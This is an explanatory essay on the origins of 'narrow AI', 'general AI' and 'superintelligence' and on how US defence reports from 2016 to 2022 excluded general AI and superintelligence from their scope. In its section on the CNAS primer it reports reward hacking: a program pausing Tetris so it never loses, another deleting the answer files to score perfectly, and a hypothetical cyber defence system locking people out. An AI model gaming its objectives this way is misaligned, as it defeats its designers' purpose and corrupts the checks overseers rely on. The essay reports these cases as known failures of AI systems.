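# Narrow AI, general AI and the exclusion of superintelligence from security policy

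## What do "narrow AI", "general AI" and "superintelligence" mean, and where did the terms come from?

"Narrow AI", "general AI" and "superintelligence" are names for AI systems of increasing breadth and ability. Between 2016 and 2022 the US Department of Defense, allied governments and the research institutes that advise them published many reports on military AI. These reports often stated near the beginning that they covered only narrow AI and that general AI was decades away, and they usually excluded superintelligence at the same point. Some writers were only limiting their subject, while others also thought worries about more advanced AI were unfounded. Large language models, which are neural networks that predict text and can do many tasks they weren't separately trained for, later fitted neither the narrow nor the general category. By late 2026 general AI and superintelligence were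 both back in security policy.

A narrow AI system does one task or works in one domain. AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, played Go at a superhuman level and could do nothing else. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Such a system could draft a contract, find the fault in an engine and learn an unfamiliar office job about as well as a competent person. A superintelligence far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The usual example is a hypothetical machine that designs better computers than the best human engineers can.

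People still disagree about where general AI begins. Fortune (2026) described several recent attempts to measure it, including a Google DeepMind paper and a framework by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others. Hendrycks's team divided general intelligence into ten cognitive domains, based on a psychological model of human abilities, and gave each AI model a percentage score. The best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, scored 57%. Such a scale treats generality as a matter of degree, whereas defence writers from 2016 to 2022 mostly wrote as if there were a single threshold that no existing system had crossed.

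### The intelligence explosion

Superintelligence is the oldest of the three ideas. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traced it to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, Turing expected humans as a species to feel "greatly humbled".

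The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on Turing's code-breaking team in the Second World War, made the argument that later writers took up. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could. Its successor could design a better one again, and the sequence would become an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

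Good's argument assumes that the designers' ability keeps pace with the difficulty of further improvements. If the difficulty grows faster, the sequence levels off. The argument also relies on only one of the machine's abilities, designing machines, so a system that excelled at that but was mediocre at much else might start the same process. Good also gave a date, although his argument doesn't imply one.

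Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, brought Good's passage to new readers in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The "singularity" is the point past which human affairs as we know them could not continue, and Vinge considered the creation of superhuman intelligence its essence. He also quoted two often forgotten parts of Good's text. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. He also called it the last invention humanity need ever make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good supported building such a machine, and his paper opens by saying that human survival depends on doing so early. He expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a prediction that has proved much more accurate than his date.

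The word "superintelligence" is common today largely because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which took up Good's argument and examined how people could control a superintelligent system.

### Strong, general and narrow

The philosopher John Searle drew a different distinction, and his terms have caused confusion ever since. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used "weak AI" for the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He disputed enthusiasts' claim that a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale understood the simple stories it answered questions about. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, the program could infer that he had not eaten it.

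Searle replied with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He matches shapes according to the rules and hands out answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's. Searle argued that the man understands none of it, and that a computer running the same rules has nothing that the man lacks. Critics at Berkeley objected that although the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system of man, rules and paper does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese.

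That dispute is about whether a program can understand, not how many tasks it can do. Schank's program was about as narrow as a program can be, yet its admirers claimed it was strong AI. On Searle's view, a machine that did every human job flawlessly would still understand nothing if all it did was run a program. A defence ministry can assess what an adversary's machine could do without settling the dispute.

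"Artificial general intelligence" began as a term about the range of a system's abilities. Its earliest reported use is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war prepared for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that AGI and molecular manufacturing had implications far beyond the Pentagon's idea at the time of a "revolution in military affairs", which meant precision weapons, better sensors and networked command. He defined advanced AGI as systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs a human mind. They would not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace people in running a mine, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence or planning a battle.

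He worried for economic as much as military reasons. He argued that people limit how much a country can produce and how fast it can fight, because they tire, make mistakes and resist senseless wars. Without them, weapons production could run by itself. Two roughly equal rivals would then each feel pressure to start the build-up first, and possibly to strike first. He also thought that matching human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, since a factory could copy the machine without having to educate each copy for twenty years. He thought defence planners had defined their subject too narrowly, though defence authors later used his term for what they excluded from it.

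Few people noticed the paper, and the term was later coined again independently. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel says that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI around 2002 and needed a better title than "Real AI". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only a few years later. He had rejected "strong AI", partly because of Searle's meaning and partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unfair label for a chess program as strong as IBM's Deep Blue. He also had doubts about "general", since no real intelligence is good at everything. Goertzel remembers the book appearing in 2005, while IBM gives 2007.

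Mainstream AI had turned to solutions for particular problems, according to a summary of the movement on the technology blog web3.lu (2013). Researchers still pursuing the field's original goal adopted the name "artificial general intelligence" to set themselves apart. Goertzel, Pei Wang and others organised an Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute in 2006, fifty years after the Dartmouth project that launched the field.

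The term "narrow AI" spread largely through the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005) quotes a magazine essay in which Kurzweil defined narrow AI as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence "for specific tasks", and strong AI as machine intelligence with the full human range. IBM credits the phrase to Goertzel, but Goertzel attributes the pairing of "strong" with "narrow" to Kurzweil. Kurzweil meant "narrow" as praise. His examples included programs that diagnosed heart disease, landed aeroplanes and guided autonomous weapons. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), his "A Narrow AI Sampler" listed military uses first and was part of a discussion of strong AI. He also took general AI seriously, forecasting in the same book that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the singularity would come around 2045, according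 to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

The different meanings of these terms had already merged by the time defence analysts adopted them. In *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, a study for the US naval research centre CNA, Ilachinski (2017) defined narrow AI as "non-sentient" and limited to one narrow task, combining Searle's question with Kurzweil's. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, treats superintelligence, AGI and strong AI as the same thing.

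### How a system of 2016 worked

"Narrow" seemed an obvious description of the machines engineers were then building. The clearest account of them for defence readers was *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) by JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. It contains a primer on deep neural networks, the technique behind most of the progress at the time.

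Suppose the task is to name the animal in a photograph. The engineers first collect many photographs and label each with the correct name. They divide these at random into a training set, a validation set for checking progress and adjusting the set-up, and a test set kept back until the end. The network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs *x* by adjustable weights *w*, adds a constant *b* to get *z* = Σ*wx* + *b*, and passes on a simple function of the result, commonly *z* itself if positive and zero otherwise. The last layer has one neuron for each permitted answer, and a final step turns these neurons' values into probabilities that add up to one.

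Training starts from random weights. The network processes a labelled photograph, the software measures the gap between its output and the correct label, and an algorithm called back-propagation works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. The software then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the training set, the engineers judge the network by its score on the test set. JASON reported that computers' error rate at captioning images fell from 25% in 2011 to about 3% in 2015, against roughly 5% for people.

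Built this way, the network is of little use for other tasks. It has output neurons only for the animals on the list, so given a chest X-ray, it will still spread its probabilities over animals. The test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, so a high score is weak evidence of how well the network will handle pictures taken in other conditions. To give it a new job, engineers had to collect new labelled examples and retrain at least part of it. They could often keep the early layers, because detectors for edges and shapes are useful in many visual tasks, and a modest new data set was then enough. This practice, called transfer learning, gave systems described as narrow a small degree of generality, and JASON called it a standard protocol in computer vision.

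Such networks could also fail inside their own task. In one experiment that JASON cited, a network identified a picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern, calculated to push the picture towards another category, the network identified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person. JASON also described a street scene with an accordion player. Software could outline the people, estimate their poses and work out who was playing, but no system could discuss whether a passer-by was about to put money in the player's bag. JASON added that a large enough record of human activity might one day let the same technique handle that question, and saw no sharp boundary between the two kinds of ability.

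In 1997 a *New York Times* article said that a computer's victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. When AlphaGo later won, JASON judged that it had done so without any breakthrough in general machine cognition. Its makers had trained one network to pick good moves and another to judge positions, using about 30 million moves from human games and then several million games the program played against itself. They combined these networks with a search through possible continuations. AlphaGo was narrow, but Ilachinski concluded that essentially the same method could produce systems that equalled or beat people at anything easier than Go, provided the problem was well defined and data were plentiful. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* took the more common view that narrow intelligences never add up to a general one, because general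 intelligence depends on integrating abilities. That was a reasonable reading of the systems of the day, though nobody had shown that it must always be true.

### Why defence writers needed a position

Defence reports discussed general AI, though a report on image recognition for drones need not mention it, because their readers had already encountered the public argument about it. In November 2014 the Pentagon formally announced its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to restore its technological lead through AI, human-machine collaboration and autonomous unmanned systems. Within a few months of that, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat", and in January 2015 both men signed an open letter that welcomed AI's benefits and urged caution about its dangers. The department was about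 to invest heavily in AI, so it had to explain whether it was building what Hawking feared. JASON cited both men's statements and the letter on the first page of its introduction, and remarked that the public readily confused drones under full human control with imagined killer robots.

The field's history made it easy to be sceptical about general AI. Neural network research declined for a decade after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the simple networks of the day could not learn even the logical "exclusive or". Expert systems, which applied if-then rules taken from human specialists, had by one account reached two thirds of Fortune 500 companies by the end of the 1980s, but research on them then dwindled too. When White House officials introduced the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they called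 broad human-level machine intelligence very unlikely within 20 years, a view supported by six decades of disappointed forecasts.

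## How did the White House and the Pentagon's science advisers draw the line in 2016 and 2017?

A subcommittee formed in May 2016 wrote the National Science and Technology Council's October 2016 report. One of its chairs was Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist then serving as deputy US chief technology officer. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency all had representatives on it. Officials held five public workshops, which more than 2,000 people attended in person, and received 161 written comments. Most of the report is about civilian matters such as self-driving cars, air traffic and the workforce, but it also defines narrow and general AI and takes a position on superintelligence.

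### The chasm and the toolkit

The subcommittee used "Narrow AI" for AI that deals with specific application areas, and gave strategy games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition as examples. It defined general AI as a "notional future AI system" whose behaviour would appear at least as intelligent as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. This definition refers only to behaviour, so it avoids Searle's question about whether a program understands anything. It is also very hard to meet. A system that matched people at most office work but couldn't plan a route through a building would not meet it, yet nobody would naturally describe that system as confined to a specific application area. The subcommittee had no name for anything in between. It wrote that a "broad chasm" seemed to separate the narrow AI of the day from general AI, and put general AI at least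 decades away, though it acknowledged in a footnote that some experts expected it as early as 2030.

The evidence for the chasm was that researchers had tried for decades to reach general AI by expanding narrow solutions and had made little headway. In footnote 12, the subcommittee wrote that narrow AI is a set of separate problems rather than a single technique, and that engineers solve each problem with a shared toolkit of AI methods plus some algorithms made for it. The chess knowledge in Deep Blue, for example, does not help translate a sentence. Since each application seemed to need its own methods, it had been "infeasible" to generalise a single narrow solution into something that behaved intelligently everywhere.

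The subcommittee was carefully summarising experience. It wrote of an "apparent need" for specific methods and didn't argue that generalising was impossible in principle. But its explanation holds only as long as different applications need different methods, and two pages later it described a technology for which this was already becoming untrue. Machine learning, it wrote, is less an algorithm for one problem than "a more general approach to finding solutions for many different problems". In its example, a company that wants to detect fraudulent log-ins collects past attempts, labels each as fraudulent or genuine, and lets the software derive a rule for future attempts. With different data, the same procedure would yield a rule for something else. So by 2016 a fairly general method was producing systems that each did one job. Footnote 12 doesn't distinguish the method from those systems,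 and the difficulty of generalising a finished system is little evidence of what the method could achieve.

The researchers whom officials consulted were also less sure that narrow solutions would not generalise than the footnote implied. At the workshops, officials asked how the government could tell that general AI was approaching. Some researchers expected narrow systems to broaden gradually until one system could handle many loosely structured tasks. As a milestone, they suggested a robot that could do the full range of housecleaning as well as a person. Others would look for a single method that could do work that had previously required several. A third group pointed to specific technical obstacles, above all transfer learning. The subcommittee illustrated this with a model trained to translate English into Spanish that could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to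 write poetry in Russian. Within a few years, language models could do all of these language tasks.

The subcommittee proposed to monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials and revise the list of milestones as expert opinion changed. It wanted the government to watch for the same milestones in other countries, and it asked industry to tell the government if any seemed likely to be reached soon. It warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive.

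The subcommittee discussed superintelligence only briefly. It described Good's intelligence explosion, called it far from certain, and added that machine intelligence might keep rising gradually even after passing the human level. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the concerns were justified. Felten gave more of his own reasoning in January 2018 on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. He pointed out that in chess, extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains in playing strength. He found it very plausible that designing machines works the same way, and thought that people who predict an explosion have to show why it wouldn't. He conceded that nobody can know for sure.

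People who worried about superintelligence were pleased with the report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group founded on that worry, called the outcome "very promising", chiefly because the subcommittee had acknowledged the debate and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) also reprints some of the written comments, which were divided. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main US society of AI researchers, wrote that most researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom had described it, and that successes such as AlphaGo had given people the false impression that machines had general intelligence. It also called research on making AI safer urgent. Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four topics for such research, including how to build a system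 that has no incentive to resist being switched off. An employee of the defence contractor Boeing, one of the more worried commenters, thought nobody should impede narrow AI but that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

### What the Pentagon asked JASON

JASON completed its study three months later, in January 2017. The panel dates from the 1950s and is named after the Greek hero. Mecklin (2019), in *Why did Defense end its contract with the legendary Jason group?*, described its members as top-level experts who study security-related science for the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies. The nonprofit MITRE Corporation managed the contract. Unlike many government advisory panels, JASON insists on choosing its own members (Federation of American Scientists, 2020), which makes it hard for an agency to arrange the answer it wants. The Pentagon can still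 ignore the advice, according to the Project On Government Oversight. In 2019 defence officials tried to let the contract lapse, and Congress directed the department to make a new arrangement with the panel, the Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported.

The panel showed its independence in this study by giving its sponsor, the office of the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, an unwelcome answer. The office had argued for general AI in its statement of work, which JASON printed in an appendix. It wrote that self-driving cars, robot vacuum cleaners and planetary probes worked reasonably well in structured, well-specified settings, but that such systems adapted poorly in the unstructured, uncertain environments that mattered most to the military. To get machines that could cope with many situations, and with both friendly and hostile agents, the office wrote,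 "we must develop the science base for general machine intelligence". David Han, the official who arranged the briefings, called his opening talk "JASON Study on Artificial General Intelligence".

This office saw general AI as a way to fix a practical weakness of narrow systems. A battlefield is among the most open environments, and an enemy will deliberately create conditions that the designers did not foresee.

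The office asked the panel four questions, including whether researchers had made the breakthroughs needed for machines to acquire knowledge in a general way, by drawing on varied sources and organising what they learned so they could reason with it. JASON answered "Generally speaking, no". It said that recent progress was enormous and applied to many areas, but still came one domain at a time.

The office also asked about reasoning, planning and problem solving in large, uncertain and only partly known domains. The panel replied that deep learning did work in some partly known, open domains, most notably for self-driving vehicles in cities, but that this progress had not come from creating "elements of general intelligence". The office had wanted general intelligence so that machines could handle open environments. If deep learning could handle some of those environments without it, the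 office might not need general intelligence at all. Alternatively, the ability to cope with a city street may itself be an element of general intelligence, and the panel may have withheld the name because it knew how the system worked.

The example was also weaker than the answer suggested. The panel wrote in its executive summary that policy now limited self-driving vehicles more than technology did. But in a later chapter it estimated that autonomous military ground vehicles would take at least a decade of challenging work, since civilian cars were only then becoming acceptable in benign conditions. It listed remaining problems, including snow, old lane markings left after roadworks, careless children and windblown garbage cans. By that account, the office was right that current systems failed in open environments, and the panel disagreed only with the proposed remedy.

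In a third question, the office asked whether scientists understood human social cognition well enough to design machines that users would trust. The panel answered "No" without elaborating, but it saw considerable potential in systems that represent their users' goals and plans.

The last question, which took up the open letter that Hawking and Musk had signed, was whether the department could trust AI agents to perform correctly and verify that they would do what people wanted, with enough security and control built in. JASON replied that verification was immature and devoted a chapter to explaining why. A trained network contains millions or billions of weights, and nobody can tell from them how it will respond to every possible input. Two networks trained for the same job, but on data presented in a different order, will probably give different outputs in rare cases. The panel called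 this a serious issue and a potential roadblock to military use, especially in lethal systems. It used the software engineer Mary Shaw's description of how a field moves from craft through commercial production to professional engineering, and judged that deep learning was somewhere early in the commercial stage. The White House subcommittee had used the same scheme. Both groups therefore took the question of control seriously as long as it concerned existing systems.

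### Who briefed the panel

The briefings took place on 27 and 28 June and 6 July 2016. Fifteen people spoke, not counting the sponsor's two officials. They included Peter Norvig of Google and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who wrote a popular AI textbook together, and Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. John Launchbury came from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and other speakers came from the research offices of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Judging by the talks' titles, general AI had a fair hearing. Six mentioned general or human-level intelligence, including Russell's "Prospects for General Intelligence" and a talk on deep learning and general intelligence by Honglak Lee of the University of Michigan.

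Norvig was the only speaker from a company. Nobody came from DeepMind or OpenAI, the two laboratories best known for pursuing general AI through deep learning. The panel did describe DeepMind's work, including an algorithm that learned dozens of 1970s video games from only the pixels on the screen and an instruction to raise the score, and beat people at about half of them. All the briefings were unclassified, and the panel heard nothing about the department's own development programmes. It said the speakers bore no responsibility for its conclusions.

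### "At best uninformed"

In the best-known sentence of the study, which is in the introduction, JASON wrote that to most computer scientists the claimed existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed". It cited no survey of computer scientists. It argued that the warnings came from dire predictions about AGI, which it called one small area of AI research, and didn't match the areas where the field was advancing fastest. It saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI to match the one in AI.

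In support, the panel quoted a group of prominent AI researchers convened by Stanford University, who had found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent threat to humankind". The group considered the period up to 2030 and thought machines with their own long-term goals were unlikely in the near future. This judgement is more limited than the panel's. Hawking had warned about what "full artificial intelligence" could do once developed, and gave no date in the words the panel quoted, so a person could accept everything the Stanford group wrote and still share his worry. "Uninformed" also fits badly with the list of speakers, since Russell had signed the open letter and helped to write the research agenda published with it.

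The argument depends on treating AGI as a research community. The panel measured AGI by its number of researchers and its funding, both small, and placed it within knowledge representation and reasoning, a branch of AI that stores facts explicitly and draws conclusions from them. Elsewhere it used the same term for the ability to perform any intellectual task that a person can. A community's size is a reasonable guide to what it will soon produce, but a poor guide to when machines will acquire an ability, because researchers in a different branch may get there first. This had already happened with Go, which was once thought to require something close to human intelligence and was mastered using deep learning and search.

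The panel's Finding 2 was that AI successes kept shifting the boundary between existing AI and "hoped-for AGI", and would continue to do so, and that AGI was at most a small part of AI's relevance to the department's mission. Finding 3 was that using AI to augment people was closer to implementation. The panel had also reviewed the elements of the Third Offset Strategy, such as systems that react faster than a person and weapons that operate autonomously under cyber attack, and concluded that none depended on future advances in AGI. This was the strongest part of its case, since a department can judge what its existing plans require without forecasting anything. However, the conclusion does not address what an adversary with general AI might do to those plans.

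Recommendation 3 was that the department keep its AGI research portfolio "modest", because AGI was not "currently a rapidly advancing area of AI", and support human augmentation instead. The sponsor had asked how to build a science of general intelligence, so this was close to a refusal. The practical effect on general AI is harder to judge, because Recommendation 1 was to track and fund the most dynamic areas of AI, including deep learning, which later produced the systems with the widest range of abilities. If the department had followed both recommendations, it would have cut back research labelled AGI but still funded work that led towards it.

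### No bright line

The White House subcommittee had seen a chasm between narrow and general AI. But JASON, in its chapter on deep learning, saw "no clear, bright line" between what computer vision could already do and tasks that people might think still required general intelligence. One such task was discussing whether a passer-by would put money in an accordion player's tip bag, which no system could do in 2016. To answer, a person draws on knowledge of buskers, money, politeness and how people walk when they are about to stop. The panel thought it "by no means impossible" that a large enough data set of human activity would let a system discuss such questions.

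If that is right, the vision systems of 2016 lacked only the data for this small piece of general intelligence. The panel didn't predict that the data would ever exist, and talking plausibly about one street scene falls far short of matching people at every cognitive task. But the example removes the reason to be confident that general AI needed a revolution of its own, since extending the existing one might be enough for at least some tasks.

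Finding 2 has a similar difficulty. Over twenty years, machines had mastered chess and then Go, and each time people decided that the game had not required general intelligence after all. The panel took this as a reason to be unimpressed by successes in particular tasks. One could equally conclude that nobody knows in advance which tasks require general intelligence, and that "AGI" had come to mean whatever machines could not yet do. If the term is used that way, there can never be signs of progress in AGI, because any progress counts as ordinary AI. The White House subcommittee had noticed that people similarly tend to stop calling a problem "AI" once its solution is well known.

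A technical section of the study bears on how the shortage of data might end. It explains how to train a language model using a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what came before. Engineers feed the network a sentence word by word, and at each step the correct output is the next word. After several words, the network's internal state represents everything it has processed so far, and it can use this to translate the sentence or answer questions about it. No one has to label the data by hand, because the next word is already in the text. Written text also records a vast range of human activity, including how people treat buskers. JASON did not connect this section with the tip bag, and listed dependence on large labelled data sets as one of its findings, with exceptions only in "special cases".

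It also said that networks became more accurate when the training data, the network and the computing power grew together. Engineers at the time chose networks that they could train within two weeks on a small cluster of 8 to 16 graphics processors. Doubling both the network and the data would quadruple the computing needed. The panel expected smaller gains from chip manufacturing than in the past and looked to better chip designs and more efficient networks to compensate. It found that, increasingly, only large organisations could afford cutting-edge research. These points and the tip-bag passage together raise the question of how much such an organisation would have to spend to cross the line. The statement of work did not include that question, and neither the findings nor the recommendations address it.

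The panel knew it could be wrong about which areas of AI would advance. In a section called "What Is On the Sidelines", it listed areas that it did not think were about to make rapid progress. It called the list subjective and recalled that neural networks had long been neglected before they became the most popular subject in the field. It also qualified its advice on AGI, though more mildly, with the word "currently".

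### How people received the study

The press dropped most of the panel's qualifications. The Federation of American Scientists, whose researcher Steven Aftergood first reported on the study, summarised it mostly accurately but added that sentient machines "may be permanently in the realm of fiction". The panel had not written that, and sentience was not part of its definition of AGI. The technology site ITPro went further with the headline *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*, although the panel had ruled nothing out.

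The Defense Department was noncommittal. A spokesperson quoted in Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* said the department carefully considers all of the panel's recommendations when deciding on research investments. Aftergood told the same outlet that the reports don't set policy but are often influential and serve as a "reality check" for officials. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter, agreed with the panel that existential threats were unlikely in the near term. He was more concerned about an arms race in autonomous weapons and wanted a treaty to prevent one. Andrew Owen Martin, secretary of a British society for AI research, agreed with the panel and thought fears of an existential threat were overblown. He went further, calling AGI "not even possible" and comparing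 its pursuit to digging a tunnel to the moon.

In July 2017 Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan completed a study for the director of IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency. Like many others, they expected AI to transform espionage and autonomous weapons. According to The Washington Times (2017), they also called it "speculative but plausible" that general AI, and especially superintelligence, posed a potentially existential threat to humanity. JASON had dismissed that prospect six months earlier.

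## How did the line spread through defence guidance and think-tank reports from 2018 to 2022?

After 2017 the distinction between narrow and general AI spread from specialist studies to the briefings that officers, officials and members of Congress read to learn what AI was. Most writers gave it only a sentence or two, but they used it for different purposes. Some described existing systems as narrow and said no more about it. A few included a scope statement, a sentence saying which kind of AI the report covers, and left general AI out. Others added that people who feared general AI, or expected it soon, had misunderstood the technology. Several official definitions, including the one in US defence law, did not make the distinction.

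### Describing the systems of the day

The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress and their staff, adopted the distinction between narrow and general AI early. Its *Overview of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2017) called current AI "narrow (or weak)" because engineers tailored each system to particular applications or tasks. It defined general, or "strong", AI as intelligent behaviour across a range of cognitive tasks, which was "unlikely to occur for decades, according to most analysts". The terms "weak" and "strong" came from Searle, who had not used them to distinguish systems by the range of tasks they could perform.

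Six months later, Daniel Hoadley, an Air Force fellow, wrote the first edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018). He defined narrow AI as algorithms for "specific problem sets like game playing, image recognition, and self-driving vehicles", and added, "All current AI systems fall into the Narrow AI category." He also wrote, "Experts generally agree that it will be many decades before the field advances" to general AI, by which he meant human-level intelligence across a broad range of tasks. This timeline claim was firmer than the earlier one, which had cited "most analysts" and said only "decades".

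The Congressional Research Service updated its report regularly, but the sentence about experts is the same in the November 2019 and November 2020 editions, apart from a small change of grammar. In the surrounding text, the analysts replaced "self-driving vehicles" with "navigation" in the list of narrow problems and updated the figures for the Defense Department's unclassified AI spending. That spending rose from just over $600 million in fiscal 2016 to $927 million in 2020 and $2.5 billion in 2021, though the last figure includes autonomy. Two and a half years was too short a time to make a forecast of "many decades" out of date, so repeating it was not a mistake in itself. But readers had no date or milestone by which to judge whether it still held, whereas the White House subcommittee of 2016 had at least proposed a list of milestones to watch.

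In these editions, the analysts classed every existing system as narrow, put general AI many decades off, and began the next sentence, on investment, with "Nevertheless". They didn't dismiss narrow AI, reporting that most observers expected AI to have at least an evolutionary effect on combat and perhaps a revolutionary one. A congressional staffer could easily have concluded that general AI needed no attention from Congress, although the analysts neither argued for that nor formally excluded general AI.

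In June 2018, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, released *Artificial Intelligence*, a primer for policymakers by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz. They called current systems "narrow" because "their expertise is confined to a single domain", and contrasted them with hypothetical future systems "that could apply expertise more broadly". This definition of general AI is much less demanding than human-level intelligence across a broad range of tasks, and a machine could meet it while remaining far less capable than a person. They gave no date for general AI. They wrote that machines lacked, "at least for now", the flexible reasoning of someone who makes coffee, takes a call from work and then puts shoes on a toddler.

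In the primer, Scharre and Horowitz used the word "narrow" to warn that a system that outperforms people in one setting may fail suddenly when the setting changes, and may not detect the change. This warning was more useful than a forecast to an officer deciding where to use a new tool. They called the problem brittleness and wanted human supervisors who could step in and halt the system.

To show that AI was narrow, Scharre and Horowitz pointed out that machines carried little learning from one task to another. A person who has learned one skill picks up a related one faster, but a neural network that trains on a second task tends to lose the first, because the new training alters the same weights. Engineers call this "catastrophic forgetting". DeepMind's AlphaZero, released in December 2017, was a single algorithm that could learn Go, chess or the Japanese game shogi. But DeepMind had to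 train a separate version for each game, and what one version learned was of no use to the others. Scharre and Horowitz concluded that this restricted each AI system to a single task.

Scharre and Horowitz gave a counterexample in their next paragraph. In February 2018 DeepMind trained one system to perform 30 tasks in a simulated environment. It learned new tasks without forgetting old ones, and learning some tasks made it better at others. They also described a Google translation system that had trained on Portuguese-English and English-Spanish, and could then translate Portuguese into Spanish without having seen any examples of that pair. The DeepMind system was arguably still narrow in the sense of having a single domain, because all 30 tasks took place in one simulated environment, but not in the sense of having a single task. Scharre and Horowitz used "narrow" in both senses, and they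 reported the result as progress on a known weakness without asking whether the category needed to change.

Scharre and Horowitz set general AI aside but still discussed the problem of control. They explained "reward hacking", in which a system meets its goal as literally stated but defeats the purpose. One program learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so that it would never lose. Another deleted the files that held the correct answers to its test and so received a perfect score. Scharre and Horowitz imagined a cyber defence system that learns that people are a major source of malware and locks them out of the network. People who worry about superintelligence fear the same kind of failure in a machine too capable for anyone to correct. The primer presents it as a flaw of current systems, alongside advice about realistic testing and human supervision.

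### Leaving general AI out

The plainest exclusion is on a September 2019 slide in *AI Study*, by David Martinez of MIT Lincoln Laboratory: "We will address: Narrow AI not General AI" (Martinez, 2019). The laboratory, a research centre, did the work under an Air Force contract. Martinez was only stating his scope. He gave no forecast and no opinion on whether general AI was dangerous or even possible.

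The choice suited Martinez's aim, which was to identify the AI technologies the government should develop itself and those it should adopt from industry. He contrasted companies, which have plenty of labelled data, fast data links and customers who tolerate errors, with the armed forces, which have little labelled data, intermittent links and an enemy who takes countermeasures. A planner can deal with these differences without taking a view on general AI.

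Martinez defined narrow AI as computer systems that perform tasks which "augment human intelligence", such as perceiving, learning, classifying, abstracting, reasoning or acting. He adapted the definition from the Oxford dictionary with advice from Patrick Winston, an MIT professor. Nothing in it limits a system to one task or domain, so a machine that could do all six things in every field would still count as narrow if it assisted people. Martinez had excluded general AI by name, but his definition distinguishes machines by their role rather than their range. On the previous slide, he introduced his study of narrow AI with one of the oldest warnings about advanced AI. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

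De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs (2017) had already shown that defence researchers could cover narrow, general and superintelligent AI together, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, a Hague Centre for Strategic Studies report with funding from the Dutch defence ministry. They reported that most experts expected general AI by the middle of the century, which put it "within the time horizon of current long-term defense planning". They therefore saw a wait of about three decades as a reason to plan.

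### Treating general AI as a misunderstanding

In October 2020, Andrew Ilachinski updated his 2017 study for CNA, which had defined narrow AI as "non-sentient". Ilachinski (2020) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that existing AI was narrow and was not AGI, which he illustrated with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He wrote that true AGI was "at best, decades off (and may, indeed, never materialize)", and regretted that people so often mistook current narrow systems for AGI.

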